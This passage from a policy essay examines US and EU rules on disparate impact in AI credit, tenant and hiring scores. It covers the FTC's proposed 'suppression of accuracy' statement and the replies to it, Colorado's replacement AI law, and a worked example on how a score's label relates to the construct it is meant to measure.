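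The CFPB's reason was that the Act's text doesn't mention disparate-impact claims and has none of the language about effects that supports such claims under other laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have sued. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on 21 July, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the two sides will be filing arguments until 12 January 2027. The court will have to interpret the statute, which it can do without deciding how well default measures creditworthiness.

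### The FTC's theory of suppressed accuracy

In a second executive order, in December 2025, Trump presented disparate-impact rules as a threat to accuracy. He singled out Colorado's 2024 AI law and wrote that it could "force AI models to produce false results" (quoted in Arnold & Porter, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). He directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The order gave the FTC 90 days (Moriarty, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026). The FTC (2026) announced a proposed statement on 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote, and took comments until the end of July.

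The FTC's argument has five steps:

1. AI companies present their systems as aiming to give users the best possible answer.
2. Users therefore reasonably expect that outputs serve their own objectives and not hidden ones.
3. A company that deliberately steers outputs towards another objective, without adequately disclosing it, is likely to deceive them. (Mistakes that come from the limits of the technology don't count.)
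4. A developer that fears liability for disparate impact may alter outputs in this way.
5. Obeying a state law is no defence, and federal law overrides a state law to the extent that the two conflict.

When applied to disparities, the argument depends on the output having been accurate before the developer altered it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) says the theory is about steering a model "away from a correct answer".

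The proposal offers little evidence that companies are steering outputs this way. BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) notes that all but one of its examples are hypothetical, and that the exception is an ordinary case of a company exaggerating what its product could do. Moriarty adds that the legal analysis covers what companies claim about their models, not what the models' answers contain. On that reading, a company may give a chatbot any slant unless it expressly or implicitly promises otherwise.

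The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed at the end of August 2026, and no final version appears to have been published by early December. Even a final statement would only announce how the FTC intends to enforce the law. Courts would decide whether it overrides any law Colorado has passed.

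### The replies

Some commenters wanted the FTC to adopt the policy. CyberScoop reported that the America First Legal Foundation, a conservative group, urged the agency to adopt it "in full," arguing that leading models present liberal values as neutral truths. That complaint is mostly about chatbots' opinions and has little to do with risk scores.

The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, called the choice between accuracy and compliance with discrimination law a "false dichotomy". It argued that training data often under-represent some groups and over-represent communities of colour in criminal records, so the resulting models are likely to be inaccurate. Discrimination law would then improve accuracy by making developers look for these faults.

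The ACLU's best example is a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men pursued jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. The algorithm may have correctly predicted who would pursue a job, but it was a poor guide to who could do one, and the ACLU can explain why. The ACLU's point about criminal records is weaker as it stands, because a group's over-representation in them could reflect enforcement, offending or both.

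The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) also argued that bias itself causes inaccurate outputs, and that it arises without any state law requiring companies to change anything. It thought the FTC's theory had the bizarre implication that a company could deceive its customers by fixing a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and rejects "similarly situated" Black ones. The example is persuasive because it stipulates that the applicants are alike, which is what people disagree about in a real dispute.

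The Lawyers' Committee also doubts that automated systems can reliably predict human behaviour at all. But a score can predict individuals poorly and still accurately estimate the average difference between groups.

Sayyed (2026), a former FTC official, agrees with the proposal in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that consumers should know when a system pursues objectives they wouldn't expect. But the FTC never defines "accuracy". Sayyed argues that the idea makes sense for factual questions, but that a request for marriage advice has no single correct answer. Sayyed also objects that the FTC applies its principle selectively, because the proposal exempts some refusals made for safety reasons even though they too frustrate the user's objective.

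Sayyed's reply on state law is probably the most damaging to the FTC's case. Deception is a mismatch between what a company says and what its product does. A company can therefore change its model to satisfy Colorado, tell its customers about the change, and comply with both laws. The FTC itself accepts that adequate disclosure can prevent deception.

The think tank TechFreedom objects that the FTC can't police claims of accuracy without judging accuracy itself, which the First Amendment doesn't let it do for non-commercial speech (Szóka, Jung and Boulton 2026, *Comments of TechFreedom*). It notes that in 2004 an FTC chairman declined to investigate Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant evaluating the news. The objection is strong when a chatbot is answering political questions, but weaker for a tenant score, which a landlord uses to decide who gets a flat.

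### When removing a gap improves accuracy

The order's assumption that adjustment makes outputs false and the ACLU's assumption that it makes them truer both depend on the label. Suppose that a tenant-screening company trains a model on eviction filings, which landlords make against 12 percent of tenants in group A and 8 percent in group B. The landlords who buy the score want to know who will seriously fall behind on rent. The company can leave the 4-point gap in average scores or remove it:

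| True rate of serious arrears, A | True rate, B | True gap | Error in the gap if the company leaves it | Error if the company removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 8% | 6 points | 2 points | 6 points |
| 12% | 8% | 4 points | None | 4 points |
| 10% | 8% | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| 8% | 8% | None | 4 points | None |

Removing the gap brings the average difference closer to the truth only if less than half of the recorded gap is real. That is probably true for drug arrests but probably not for late loan payments. Even when it is true, a crude adjustment can make the ranking of individual tenants worse, so a better label is usually preferable.

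The FTC's own test depends on what the user wanted, so it raises the same question about the label. The unadjusted score is accurate for a landlord who wants to know how likely a tenant is to face an eviction filing, but it may not be for one who wants to know who will pay the rent. If landlords near group A's homes file sooner over the same arrears, the score doesn't match what the second landlord wanted, even before any state law is considered. If the deception theory is applied neutrally, as Sayyed recommends, it might therefore also apply to a company that sells a score trained on filings as a measure of reliability, without evidence that it is one.

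### Answers about groups and scores for people

The phrase "truthful output" fits a chatbot's answer about a published statistic much better than it fits a score for one person. If a user asks what share of the people arrested for non-fatal violent crime in the United States in 2018 were Black, the answer in Beck's figures is 33 percent. A chatbot that answered 12.5 percent, which is Black people's share of the population, would be wrong even if its developer had good intentions.

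Such answers can still confuse a label with the construct it stands for. If the user had asked who *commits* these crimes, it would be wrong to give 33 percent without explanation, since victims described 28.9 percent of offenders as Black. A careful chatbot would give both figures and explain what each measures.

The probability that a particular applicant will default depends on which other people the model groups her with, as Hu's example of Emily showed. An official can't look up that probability, only whether she later missed a payment, and one outcome can't show whether 10 or 15 percent was the right estimate.

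The legal questions differ too. The ACLU separates a model's expressive outputs, which the First Amendment may protect, from its use in decisions about jobs, housing or credit, which governments have long regulated. The Lawyers' Committee distinguishes AI that consumers use from AI that others use on them. The FTC's example of a developer who corrects "historical injustices" concerns the answer to a factual question, while Colorado's law concerns decisions about people. The two can overlap, since an employer who asks a chatbot to rank job applicants is still making a decision about people.

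### What Colorado requires

Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. An early version of the bill, Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Engrossed* (2024), defined algorithmic discrimination in terms of "unlawful differential treatment or impact". That definition would generally exclude a disparity that an employer can justify as necessary for the job, because such a disparity is generally not unlawful. Moriarty notes that the law required measures against discrimination but did not expressly require anyone to build ideological bias into a model. Still, the worry behind the December order had some basis, because a cautious developer might have removed a justified gap to avoid the risk of a lawsuit.

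The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies mainly on disclosure. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Organisations must tell people when they use such technology. A person who gets an adverse decision must receive an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a human to review the decision, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). Developers must tell their customers about a system's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data.

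None of these duties requires a developer to change a score. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC still worries that developers could be liable for their customers' discrimination. But the report by 葉 says that in a discrimination suit under state law, developers and users share liability according to fault, and a developer is liable only if the customer used the system as intended. Individuals can't sue for breaches of the new law's own duties. The state attorney general enforces those duties and, until 2030, must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation.

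People can also ask how to correct wrong personal data, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that opinions, predictions and scores are not correctable. A tenant could therefore have someone else's eviction filing removed from their record, but couldn't use this right to argue that filings are a poor measure of who pays the rent.

The detailed rules were still in draft in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

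### The European Union

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 also shifts the burden of proof. Once someone establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove that there was none. If a neutral rule disadvantages one group, that side can justify it by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim.

An accurate prediction isn't always a sufficient defence. EU law once let insurers charge men and women different premiums if relevant and accurate data showed that their risks differed. In 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that provision without needing to find the insurers' statistics wrong.

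The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with bias in data more directly than American law does. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring, must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. They must also address their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, which means asking how the label relates to the construct. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, so they might not need to guess people's race the way American auditors of lenders often do. These duties were originally to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.
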